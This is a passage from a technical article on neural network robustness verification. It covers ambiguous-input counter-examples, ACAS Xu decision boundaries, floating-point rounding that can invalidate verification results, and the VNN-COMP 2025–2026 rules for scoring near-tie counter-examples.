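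On the MNIST network they had checked by hand, false positives fell from 79 to 22, while the number of images with any counter-example fell only from 695 to 682. So for nearly all of these images, the network could also be pushed into a class the ensemble did not accept. Most of the false positives depended on which counter-example the verifier happened to return first, and a more specific query would have produced a more convincing one.

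### When the violation still counts

The standard definition of local robustness makes no exception for ambiguous inputs. If a developer has claimed local robustness for every image in a test set, a counter-example near an ambiguous image refutes the claim just as one near a clear image would. A developer who considers this unfair should state a weaker property in advance, such as the ensemble-guided one. Instability can matter even when both readings of an image are defensible. If slight changes in lighting switch the answer of a machine that reads postcodes, it may send the same letter to different towns on different days.

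The objection about unrealistic inputs is weaker for control systems with few inputs. The five inputs of an ACAS Xu network describe the relative position, directions and speeds of two aircraft. Most combinations of these inputs describe an encounter that could happen, even if rarely, whereas most combinations of 784 pixel values don't depict anything. Some verification problems explicitly cover the whole domain. The cersyve benchmark that Ladner and colleagues describe contains control tasks with two to six state variables, and its safety properties must hold for every state in a bounded space, including unusual ones.

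However, an ACAS Xu counter-example is not always a fault, even when the input is realistic. The networks must change their advice somewhere between situations that require a weak left turn and those that require a strong one. Any input within the verification radius of that change has a counter-example, even if the change is in the right place. Someone who starts with the inputs that have the smallest margins will find many of these counter-examples, and an expert has to judge whether the change of advice is dangerous.

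### Counter-examples close to a tie

A counter-example also has to remain valid when the software or hardware changes. Computers use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds intermediate results, so the order of operations can change the outcome. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, while subtracting first gives 1. Differences between two runs of a network are usually far smaller than this, but they can change which of two nearly equal logits is larger.

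Jia and Rinard (2020) showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that floating-point errors can invalidate proofs of robustness, because verifiers typically reason about exact real numbers. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect the order and precision of floating-point operations and exploit them to mislead verifiers. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable. These networks were deliberately malicious, but some ordinary counter-examples in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* violated the property on one kind of hardware and not on another.

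This problem matters more when the search starts from small-margin inputs. If the margin at the starting input is smaller than the rounding error, the class assigned to that input, which the rest of the ball is supposed to share, depends on the implementation. The counter-examples can also be very close to a tie between classes, because a search that stops at the first change of class has often only just crossed the boundary. Attacks that look for the nearest counter-example also produce near-ties. On one CIFAR-10 network tested by Ngnawé and colleagues, 99% of the counter-examples from such an attack had a margin of about 0.01 or less.

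The 2025 organisers responded by scoring the results twice, once strictly and once with a small tolerance. But with a tolerance, two contradictory answers could both seem right, or a correct proof could be penalised. Suppose the original class leads everywhere in a ball, but by only 0.00005 at some points. An UNSAT answer is then correct, but with an output tolerance of 0.0001, those points would pass as counter-examples. This may be why one tool, SobolBox, had 55 incorrect results under strict scoring and 437 with the tolerance.

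The 2026 rule is a compromise. It requires a counter-example to satisfy the input constraints exactly, but has a separate category for outputs that miss the output condition by up to 0.0001. A counter-example that meets the output condition exactly overrules any tool that answered UNSAT, while one in the separate category earns full points but cannot overrule another tool's UNSAT answer. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the verdict still depends on the implementation, although the fixed software environment makes it reproducible within the competition.

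Users can often avoid borderline cases by continuing the search after the first counter-example. In the two-neuron network, the ball of radius 0.2 around $x=0.1$ contains the counter-example $x=-0.0001$, where the new class leads by only 0.00005. At $x=-0.1$, the edge of the ball, it leads by 0.05. If no point in the ball gives the new class a clear lead, the user should rerun the counter-example on the software and hardware that will run the network in practice.
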